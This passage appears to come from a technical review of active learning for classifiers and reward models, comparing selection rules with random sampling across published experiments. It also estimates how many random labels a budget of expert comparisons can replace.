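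With the same number of labels, image and text classifiers often reach similar accuracy whether the examples are chosen by active learning or at random, and studies disagree about which selection rule works best. Experiments on reward models have found label savings ranging from tenfold to none.

### Unstable gains on image and text classifiers

Disappointing results for active learning go back more than a decade. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 earlier benchmarks. In one from 2013, random sampling beat most selection rules in 89% of the experiments. A 2018 comparison on 47 datasets found no consistent gain over random sampling. In 2023 another team repeated a large 2021 comparison and got noticeably different results. More than half of the rules they examined had no significant advantage over random sampling.

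Many of these benchmarks used simple models, but deep networks have the same problem. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) cites *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, by Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), for the warning that selection rules can do no better than random sampling, or worse, when the first labels are few, the batches are large or the data shift. It also cites 2019 work by Lowell and colleagues as evidence that active learning does not always give better results. *BoSS*, by Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026), describes a 2022 study by Munjal and colleagues in which no rule was consistently best and the results depended heavily on how the researchers tuned training between rounds. A network trained on 1,000 labels needs different training settings from one trained on 10,000, so a rule can appear to save labels when researchers have merely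 tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

The recommendations also contradict each other. Margin sampling requests labels for examples where the network gives its two most probable classes nearly equal probability. Two of the larger recent benchmarks recommend it, while two others favour BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from one another. In a comparison of seven rules for annotating long environmental sound recordings, margin sampling was the only one that never beat random sampling.

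Gonsior and colleagues suspected that experimental settings explain these contradictions. They ran 28 rules on 92 datasets with 100 combinations of seed set and test split, six batch sizes and three kinds of model. That is about 4.6 million combinations in total, compared with at most about 140,000 in earlier surveys. They conclude that two benchmarks with different settings agree only by chance, and that even the choice of software implementation for a given rule has a surprising influence.

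To measure how much room for improvement is left, Huseljic and colleagues built BoSS, an oracle that sees the labels before it chooses. In each round, existing rules propose candidate batches, and BoSS retrains the network's last layer on each and keeps the batch that improves accuracy most. On image datasets, the best practical rules fell noticeably short of BoSS, especially when there were many classes. A better rule might not be able to close that gap, because BoSS uses labels that a practical rule can't see. In the earlier search for a cut-off, someone who already knew the answer could have confirmed it with two labels, one just above and one just below, while binary search needs ten.

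The gain also depends on the data. In *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), random sampling did worse than most selection rules on text and tabular data, and on one text collection the gap widened as labels were added. On some image datasets, all the methods performed similarly at most label budgets.

Nearly all these experiments use stored labels and treat them as correct. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead paid freelance workers to label 3,000 texts from each of three collections, with nine or ten people labelling each text. The workers' average accuracy was about 74% on news articles, 79% on consumer complaints and 57% on film plots. The researchers trained a BERT language model on 500 clean labels and then on the workers' labels over ten rounds.

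None of their seven selection rules was best on all three collections. On the news articles, the three leading rules did not beat random sampling at the 5% level (p-values of 0.08 to 0.13). On the film plots, the best rule did ($p = 0.01$). For the complaints, Totakura and colleagues write that every rule significantly outperformed random sampling, but their results include a p-value of 0.47 for entropy sampling, a standard uncertainty rule. Rules that asked several workers about the same text tended to do better than rules that sought the single best worker.

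### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Which rule works depends partly on how many labels a developer can afford. Huseljic and colleagues give the example of TypiClust, a rule that groups examples into clusters and selects the most typical ones for labeling. It does well in early rounds and tends to fail in later ones, while rules based on uncertainty do better once the network has been trained on more labels.

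Suppose a pool contains ten equally common kinds of answer, the network's features put each kind in its own cluster, and nearly all answers in a cluster should get the same label. Labelling one typical answer per cluster covers the pool with ten labels. Random sampling needs about 29 on average to cover every kind, because the last few take many draws to find. Uncertainty sampling can do worse than either. A network trained on only two kinds may be very confident about the other eight because they lie far from its decision boundary, and uncertainty sampling then selects none of them for labelling.

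After those ten labels, labeling more typical answers does not improve the network. Suppose that 5% of the answers lie between clusters, where the label is harder to predict. Random sampling picks one of these answers once in twenty labels on average, while uncertainty sampling can pick one every time, so the savings factor for them is up to 20. But getting them right can improve overall accuracy by at most 5 points. If experts also disagree about them, much of that improvement is impossible under any rule.

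Pretraining should allow an earlier switch from labeling typical examples to labeling uncertain ones. A pretrained network separates many kinds of example before labeling starts, so a few labels are enough to cover the clusters. Gupte, Aklilu and Nirschl (2024), in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*, studied this with two pretrained image models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and small label budgets. They report that results with these models' features challenge earlier findings about active learning. For small budgets, they propose a rule that combines uncertainty with diversity instead of relying on typical examples alone. Choosing a rule is still risky with pretrained features, however, since Huseljic and colleagues also used them and found no rule that was best throughout their tests.

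### A tenfold saving with a fixed policy

Reward models start from pretrained language models, so uncertainty might help them early. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested this in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They used a fixed policy, unlike Asghari and colleagues' experiment two years later, in which the policy changed. The policy was Gemini Nano, a small language model, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, a selection rule chose two of them, and a simulated rater picked one of the two. The rater was the same kind as in the later experiment and was built on the larger Gemini Pro. The reward model was a small network on top of Gemini Nano's frozen last layer.

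They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

- Random selection takes two responses as Gemini Nano writes them.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across ten versions of the reward model.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one of the ten versions at random and takes its favourite response, then draws another version and takes its favourite. If the two are the same, it draws again.

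Each reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and its score was how often the simulator preferred its pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 randomly collected labels with about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration, which favors high-scoring responses without estimating uncertainty, needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling, so favoring high scores alone does not account for the whole gain. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept requesting labels to reduce uncertainty about clearly poor responses.

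Two labels for the same pair agreed about 62% of the time, which implies a noise floor $\nu$ between 0.26 and 0.38 and a $1/\nu$ of 2.6 to 3.9. The measured saving is much larger than this worst-case guarantee, partly because the test, unlike the guarantee, depends mainly on the policy's best responses. Best-of-100 returns a response from about the top 1% of the policy's output, and a random pair includes such a response only about 2% of the time. Double Thompson sampling looks for those responses, so some of the saving comes from labelling the part of the distribution that the test uses.

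Another part of the saving may come from training the reward model on only the latest 3,200 labels at any time. A learner with about 3,000 selected labels still uses all of them, whereas a passive learner with 30,000 has dropped nearly nine in ten. The dropped labels did contribute earlier, but a passive learner that kept them might do better, and the experiment doesn't show by how much. Tuning is less of a worry here, since the researchers searched over regularisation strengths for every rule.

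Dwaracherla and colleagues observe that the saving grows with the number of labels, and suggest that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions. They also report that all the learning curves seem to level off, and that double Thompson sampling levels off highest. As in the UltraFeedback test, a flat passive curve inflates the savings factor, so the factor may be growing only because the small reward model has reached its capacity.

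### Labelling the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the final answer. Labelling its training data is laborious because someone has to read every step up to the first mistake. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning model QwQ-32B, instead of people, to label the selected solutions.

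The ActPRM method trains a 7-billion-parameter model with several output heads. It requests a label for a solution if the heads' average confidence is below 95% on any step up to the first predicted mistake, or if the heads disagree by more than a small threshold. The table gives results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. A perfect score is 1.

| Training data | New labels | Score |
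|---|---|---|
| 100,000 solutions, all labelled | 100,000 | about 0.673 |
| Same pool, selected by ActPRM | about 50,000 | 0.673 |
| Same pool, selected by ActPRM | about 62,500 | 0.680 |
| Then a second pool of 1,061,763, selected by ActPRM | 563,030 | 0.750 |

In the first pool, choosing what to label took about half as many labels as labelling at random. In the second, a model trained on 256,000 selected solutions scored consistently higher than one trained on 256,000 random solutions.

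Duan and colleagues also report that ActPRM beats two earlier models while using 20% and 6% as many tokens for labelling, which is a saving by factors of about 5 and 17. Most of this saving is not due to active learning, because the earlier projects used labelling procedures that needed more tokens per label. One of them labelled 860,000 solutions twice, by two different methods, and discarded those on which the methods disagreed.

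QwQ-32B scores 0.816 on the same test, so its labels contain mistakes that the reward model may learn. Duan and colleagues also trained a similar reward model on an existing set of human step labels, without selection, and it scored 0.560. The two training sets differ in size and source, so this comparison doesn't show that machines label better than people.

The selection rule may save less on the long solutions that experts most need to check, because one uncertain step sends the whole solution to the expert. If each step has an independent 5% chance of being uncertain, the rule requests labels for 40% of solutions with 10 steps, 64% with 20 and 95% with 60. Sending the expert only the uncertain steps would avoid this, if she could judge a step without reading everything before it.

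### Reward model experiments in which selection failed

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection when Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested it on more varied responses in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty open models answered about 60,000 prompts, a rule chose two answers to each, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then used the chosen pairs to train an ordinary reward model and, separately, a policy by direct preference optimisation. The table shows each model's gain over the 8-billion-parameter starting model. The reward model was scored on RewardBench 2, which tests how well it picks the better answer, and the policy's score is an average over four benchmarks.

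| Selection rule | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as noise, and by that standard infomax did no better than random selection. They introduced the last two rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, and DRTS pairs a response that might be the best with one that might be the worst.

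One explanation for the failure of double Thompson sampling is that it tends to compare two strong answers, so the reward model rarely learns what a weak one looks like. That does little harm if the developer only wants the best of 100 responses from one model, as the DeepMind experiment tested. In expert oversight, the reward model mainly has to score bad responses low, so these labels are a poor choice.

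The preference for large gaps also conflicts with Zhao and Jun's advice to favour near-ties, from which they report consistent gains. Neither experiment used expert labels, so neither shows which rule suits a group of human experts.

Selecting pairs saved more labels for policies than for reward models. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, a reduction in labels by a factor of at least 6. Reward models needed 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full set, a reduction by a factor of about 1.5. Random selection was a strong baseline for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than large gaps when training them.

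*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain over random selection. The researchers trained policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation on fresh responses, so the policy changed during the experiment and there was no separate reward model. Their selection rule takes the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 reported combinations of task, policy and judge, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family.

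Selection did help in one respect. The smallest Gemma model sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs, and its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average over three runs. With selected pairs, its accuracy stayed the same. In one run, the model's responses shrank to empty strings while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%, so a rising win rate does not rule out complete failure.

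Oh and colleagues argue that even a small gain would not justify the computing time, which rises from 9 to 181 seconds per round. The extra time matters when a model supplies the labels, but when an expert spends twenty minutes on each label, three more minutes of computing add little, even if a round yields only one label. Their result also covers only one selection rule, two datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

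The benefit of active queries can depend on how a network's uncertainty is estimated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares active and random queries under five estimation methods. With three of them, including an ensemble of networks, active queries beat random ones with high statistical significance. They did not with the paper's own method or with one based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

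### One learning curve, several savings factors

Suppose a developer trains the same reward model on random and on selected labels and gets these invented accuracies.

| Labels | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 66% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 76% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 76% | 81.5% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 82% |

The measured savings depend on the target accuracy. Reaching 70% takes 500 selected labels or 1,000 random ones, a savings factor of 2. Reaching 80% takes 2,000 selected labels or 20,000 random ones, a factor of 10. At 81%, the factor can't be calculated because random labeling never reaches that accuracy. Reporting only the 80% result therefore makes the method look five times better than reporting only the 70% result.

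The larger factor is less certain because the random curve is nearly flat at 80%. If the random accuracy at 20,000 labels is off by one point and the curve keeps its slope, the factor could be anywhere from about 7 to 15. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* therefore recommends comparing the areas under the two curves over a stated range of budgets, and publishing both curves so that others can compute any measure they want. A single speedup factor for the whole curve avoids choosing an accuracy level, but it assumes that both curves end at the same accuracy, and here they do not.

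An untuned baseline distorts the factor in the same way. If better training settings raised the random curve by two points throughout, random selection would reach 80% with about 9,000 labels, and the factor would fall from 10 to 4.5. ActPRM shows how easily this can happen. Duan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and highlighted the one that did best on the benchmark they report. Most of the others also beat random selection, so the gain is probably real, but the reported size may be too large. Their random baseline at half the budget was a checkpoint halfway through a longer training run, whereas a developer with only 50,000 labels could train on them until accuracy stopped rising.

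The count should also include the seed set. If the first 250 labels in the invented experiment were random for both methods, leaving them out would raise the savings factor at 70% accuracy from 2 to 3. In the study by Totakura and colleagues, the seed set of 500 clean labels was probably larger than all the later labels combined. Each round had a budget of 100, and a label cost between 1 and 10 depending on the worker's accuracy, so a rule that chose workers at random could buy roughly 180 labels in ten rounds. Accuracy on the news articles hardly changed during those rounds. When the researchers started one of the rules with 50 or 100 labels instead, its accuracy rose.

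They also had 10,000 clean labels for testing. A developer with few experts has no such supply, and any labels she uses to tune thresholds or decide when to stop count toward the total. Retraining also takes time. If 2,000 labels arrive in 20 batches and each retraining takes a day, the experts spend 20 days waiting. Larger batches shorten the wait, but the selection rule then has to use an older model.

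Simulated annotators make selection look easier than it is, because they follow the noise model that the reward model assumes. Their mistakes are independent, but real annotators often make the same mistakes. If the ten workers who labelled the news articles had made independent mistakes, the chance that all ten were wrong about a text would have been at most about $0.26^{10}$, or one in 700,000. All ten were wrong about 89 of the 3,000 texts. Some of these may be errors in the reference labels, but where workers share a misconception, collecting more labels from them doesn't help as it does in a simulation with independent mistakes.

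Finally, a developer may use one model to select examples for labeling and then train another model on them. The first model was uncertain about these examples, but the second may already score them correctly or be uncertain about different ones. Duan and colleagues found that such labels can still be useful. They continued training an existing process reward model on the solutions that ActPRM had selected, and its score rose from 0.735 to 0.760. They did not report training that model on equally many random labels, so the gain may come simply from adding half a million labels.

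## What saving to expect from selective expert review, and who disagrees

Suppose an organisation can afford 10,000 expert comparisons and has a pool of a million pairs of responses. At twenty minutes each, the comparisons take about 3,300 hours, nearly two working years for one expert. Theorists and practitioners disagree widely about how many randomly chosen labels those comparisons can replace.

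### A budget of 10,000 comparisons

The organisation has experts compare 2,000 pairs drawn at random. It uses the results to train a first model for the selection rule and to estimate how often the reward model disagrees with experts. The rule then picks the other 8,000 pairs. If each label on a picked pair is as useful as $s$ random labels, all 10,000 labels together are as useful as $2{,}000 + 8{,}000\,s$ random ones.

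In the worst case, label noise limits $s$ to about $1/\nu$, where $\nu$ is the noise floor. The lowest noise floor that fits 73% agreement between experts is 0.16, which limits $s$ to 6.25. If we round this down to 5 to allow for an imperfect rule, the budget is worth 42,000 random labels, or 4.2 times its size. If the noise floor were 0.05 and $s$ were 20, the budget would be worth 162,000 random labels, or about 16 times its size.

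These figures ignore constants, which matter at this scale. In the earlier example with two functions, the saving was $1/(2\nu)$, which is about 3 at a floor of 0.16 and would make the budget worth only 27,000. A 73% agreement rate also fits a floor of 0.27, which allows a factor of 3.7 and could make the budget worth 32,000. If the organisation keeps any of the 2,000 random labels for testing, those labels don't train the model.

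A fourfold saving in labels also improves the reward model less than one might expect. With 154 effective features and a noise floor of 0.16, the leading term of the passive bound gives an excess error of 5.0% for 10,000 labels and 2.4% for 42,000. The total error rate, including the noise floor, falls from 21.0% to 18.4%.

| Assumption | Each selected label counts as | Budget is worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
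| Noise floor 0.16 | 5 | 42,000 | 4.2 |
| Noise floor 0.05, easy class | 20 | 162,000 | 16 |
| Noise floor 0.05, hard class | 5 | 42,000 | 4.2 |
| Near-ties rare ($\alpha = 1$), easy class, excess error 1% | 10 | 82,000 | 8.2 |
| Near-ties rarer ($\alpha = 2$), easy class, excess error 1% | 22 | 178,000 | 18 |
| Noise floor 0.16, policy changes three times | 5, halving at each change | 20,000 | 2.0 |
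| Noise floor 0.05, easy class, policy changes three times | 20, halving at each change | 76,000 | 7.6 |

The rows for rare near-ties use the ratio between passive and active rates, $\varepsilon^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, which depends on the target error. At an excess error of 5% and $\alpha = 1$, the factor is 4.5 instead of 10, which is no better than the limit set by a noise floor of 0.16. Rare near-ties therefore help mainly when the developer needs high accuracy.

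In the last two rows, the experts label four equal batches, and each policy update halves the value of all earlier labels, whether random or selected. The 10,000 labels then count as about 4,700 fresh ones. A passive learner on the same schedule loses the same fraction of its labels' value, so the savings factor is still 4.2 or 16.

Labelling only the starting policy's responses can require more labels. If the developer then uses best-of-8 sampling, the coverage coefficient is 64/15, or about 4.3, and in the worst case the number of labels needed rises by that factor. The 42,000 labels are then only as useful as 9,800 random labels on the responses that best-of-8 returns, so the experts could have done as well by labelling 10,000 of those responses at random. Best-of-32 sampling has a coefficient of 16.25, which cancels the 16-fold saving too.

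### What the measured savings would make of the same budget

The next table puts measured savings factors into the same formula. Its third column gives the source of the responses that the random learner labelled.

| Experiment | Measured factor | Random learner's responses | Budget is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, policies | about 1 | Current policy | 10,000 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, reward models | about 1.5 | Same 30 models | 14,000 |
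| Duan and colleagues, process reward model | about 2 | Same pool of solutions | 18,000 |
| Melikidze and colleagues, policies | at least 6 | Same 30 models | at least 50,000 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues, reward model | about 10 | Same fixed policy | 82,000 |
| Asghari and colleagues, policy | more than 10 | Starting policy only | more than 82,000 |

Three of the six factors fall below the 5 used for a noise floor of 0.16, and the other three fall between 5 and 20. The three low factors don't refute the theory, because Hanneke proved that some algorithm achieves a saving of order $1/\nu$, and none of these experiments used his algorithm.

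One of those three, the tenfold saving reported by Dwaracherla and colleagues, exceeds the limit implied by their own labels, which is at most 3.9-fold. This is consistent with the theory, because the limit applies to the hardest problem with that noise floor, and theirs may have been easier.

Google Research (2025) claims a much larger saving in a post of 7 August 2025, "Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels". The task was to classify advertisements for safety. According to a blog summary with the same title by joejoe1313 (2025), 250 to 450 expert labels chosen over five or six rounds replaced about 100,000 crowd labels, a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The summary attributes the 10,000-fold figure to production systems. Agreement with experts improved by 55 to 65% for the larger model, which has 3.25 billion parameters. The technology site KOCPC reports that the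 smaller model, with 1.8 billion, roughly matched its own performance on the full dataset.

A factor of 220 would make the 8,000 selected labels equivalent to 1.8 million random ones, which is more than the whole pool. But the comparison changes both who labels and which examples they label. If crowd workers consistently misread the advertising rules, no number of crowd labels will train a model to agree with experts, and the savings factor has no finite value. KOCPC also reports that about 95% of ads are harmless. Even a rule that picked only harmful ads would find just 20 times as many per label as random sampling, so the rarity of harmful ads can't explain the ratio on its own.

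### Theorists: always a gain, or none without assumptions

In the paper presenting his theorem at NeurIPS in December 2025, Hanneke writes that "every concept class benefits from active learning in the non-realizable case", where even the best function in the class makes errors. Zhu and Nowak had written in 2022 that without low-noise conditions "no active learning algorithm can outperform the passive counterpart".

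These statements are compatible because they concern different quantities. Zhu and Nowak compare how fast the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks. Without a low-noise condition, it grows at the same rate for active and passive learning. Hanneke measures the ratio of passive to active labels, which is about $1/\nu$ and stays the same as the target shrinks. In 2011 Hanneke described the general results then known for noisy labels as "at best a constant factor improvement over passive learning". The 2025 theorem still gives a constant factor, but now for every class. A constant factor doesn't change the rate, but for the organisation above it reduces expert time from the 14,000 hours that 42,000 random labels would take to 3,300.

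Hanneke's case is strong because his theorem requires no assumption about the noise or the structure of the class. Hanneke and Yang point out that an active learner never needs more labels than a passive one, because it can request the labels the passive learner would have received. How many labels it saves is harder to guarantee. For noise-free labels, their bounds show a clear improvement when the star number is far below $d/\varepsilon$. With 154 features and an error of 1%, $d/\varepsilon$ is 15,400, but linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have an infinite star number, so they don't meet this condition.

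In the abstract of his 2023 dissertation, posted online in December 2025, Zhu writes that most existing guarantees "rely on restrictive low-noise assumptions and simple model classes". His work with Nowak supports this, since the rates they derive for neural networks assume that judgements vary smoothly and near-ties are rare. But the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence against a saving, and Duan and colleagues measured a twofold saving in a setting that none of these theorems covers. The developer can't know the saving in advance, so she has to measure it on her own data by comparing selective review with labelling randomly chosen examples.

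Other theorists try to measure the difficulty of each specific problem instead of the worst case. Zhao and Jun object that earlier guarantees for preference learning "do not capture instance-dependent difficulty". *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) studies logistic regression, the kind of model that a Bradley-Terry head on frozen features uses. On every problem, its algorithm needs at most polynomially more labels than the best possible algorithm, up to factors that are polylogarithmic in the error and the number of possible examples. If any algorithm can solve a problem with a label count that grows only polylogarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, so can this one.

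This is the most encouraging kind of result for a developer whose data are easy, but a polynomial bound can be loose. If the polynomial were a square, a problem that the best algorithm solves with 100 labels could take 10,000, the entire budget. The theorem also assumes that a logistic model describes the labels exactly, as does Zhao and Jun's theorem when they use the Bradley-Terry model. If experts judge by something that isn't in the features, this assumption fails, and selection can then do worse than random sampling.

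### Practitioners: which baseline, and whether fresh responses count

Practitioners disagree even more sharply. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains in data efficiency", and project a thousandfold gain at a million labels. In the same year, Oh and colleagues find "little to no benefit over random sampling".

Much of this gap comes from the baseline. Oh and colleagues give both learners fresh responses from the current policy, while Asghari and colleagues give their baseline only responses from the starting policy. If most of the tenfold gain comes from fresh responses, both results can hold, but Oh and colleagues' finding would still conflict with the claim that exploration alone offers an enormous gain.

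Using fresh responses shouldn't count as selection, because an expert can label random responses from the current policy as quickly as random responses from an old one. An organisation planning its expert hours benefits from the tenfold gain whatever its cause. But the cause matters when the organisation is deciding whether to build a selection rule, since random sampling from the current policy may already provide most of the benefit.

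The best argument for Asghari and colleagues' result is that they tuned all four procedures by trial and error, including the offline baseline. For the baseline, they also kept whichever saved policy had the highest win rate on the test prompts. However, the procedures also train the policy differently. The offline policy learns from two random responses to each prompt. The online policies generate 16 responses, learn from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as well as the labelled pair, and then train on a second batch of prompts that needs no labels. Part of the tenfold gain may therefore come from using the reward model more intensively, which a passive learner could also do.

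Oh and colleagues attribute their null result to strong pretraining. They argue that a pretrained model needs little steering, so alignment is mostly style transfer, for which random samples already provide what they call "cheap diversity". Their argument is strong because their baseline is fair, but it may not extend to expert review, where the labels concern whether a proof or a treatment plan is correct. They note that they didn't test code or long-form reasoning, and they leave open whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more. They also write in their abstract that selection doesn't prevent the loss of general capability, although it did prevent that loss for their Gemma model on the harmlessness task.

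Melikidze and colleagues obtained their sixfold saving with rules that favour large quality gaps between responses, and Oh and colleagues' rule also favours large predicted gaps. The difference in results may come from how the candidate responses were produced. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from thirty models of very different quality, so a rule could pair a strong answer with a weak one. Oh and colleagues used a single policy, whose responses to a prompt probably differ much less.

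Even the sixfold saving disappears against a baseline that needs no labels. Melikidze and colleagues also tried always pairing an answer from a large Qwen 3 model with one from a small Qwen 3 model and assuming that the large model's answer is better. This improved the policy by 0.137, slightly more than either of their two selection rules did. It failed for reward models, where its gain of 0.100 was far below that of random pairs. It also did much worse when they trained the policy with two other algorithms. With those algorithms, random selection did very well, but only on large datasets. A savings factor measured with one training algorithm may therefore not hold for another.

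Duan and colleagues compared equal numbers of selected and random solutions. Their comparison is some of the cleanest evidence for selection because the same model labelled both sets. Training loss was 0.05 higher on the selected solutions, which they take as a sign that these were harder and more informative. Wrong labels would also raise the loss, but the selected solutions improved the test score, which wrong labels would be unlikely to do.

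For average quality, a cautious developer would expect 10,000 selected comparisons to be worth between 14,000 and 42,000 random labels from the same policy. The lower figure uses the factor of 1.5 that Melikidze and colleagues measured for reward models, and the upper one the noise limit at a floor of 0.16. Dwaracherla and colleagues achieved a larger saving, though with a small reward model and a simulated rater.

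### Average quality or rare harmful failures

The estimate changes if the organisation mainly wants to catch rare harmful responses. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not just identify the best one, so they try to rank every pair correctly. But in expert review, one dangerous response that scores well can matter more than thousands of misranked near-ties.

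Suppose 0.1% of the million pairs, or 1,000, contain a harmful response that the reward model overrates. A random sample of 8,000 would include about eight of them. If the model's features distinguish such pairs well enough that one in ten selected pairs contains a harmful response, the experts see 800, a hundredfold gain that does not depend on $1/\nu$. But if the model confidently gives the harmful responses high scores, a rule that looks for uncertain pairs may select none. The experts could then find the fault only through the 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, which have an 86% chance of including at least one with a harmful response.

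A larger random set makes rare faults easier to find but reduces the saving from selective review. With 2,000 random labels, experts have a 95% chance of seeing any fault that affects at least 0.15% of pairs, provided they recognise it. With 5,000, they have the same chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.06% of pairs, but at $s = 5$ the budget is worth 30,000 random labels instead of 42,000.

If the organisation only wants to know how common a failure is, the saving can be much larger. Morimoto et al. (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Population Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, choose which items to label to estimate an average, and illustrate their method in simulations with nationwide electronic health records. Savings that large require information, available without expert review, that almost determines the experts' answers. Suppose an automatically measured feature splits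 the pool into two equal halves, and experts approve of 10% of responses in one half and 90% in the other. Sampling both halves equally reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 2.8. If the approval rates are 1% and 99%, the factor is 25. For a rare fault that no such feature reveals, the factor is 1, which means no saving.
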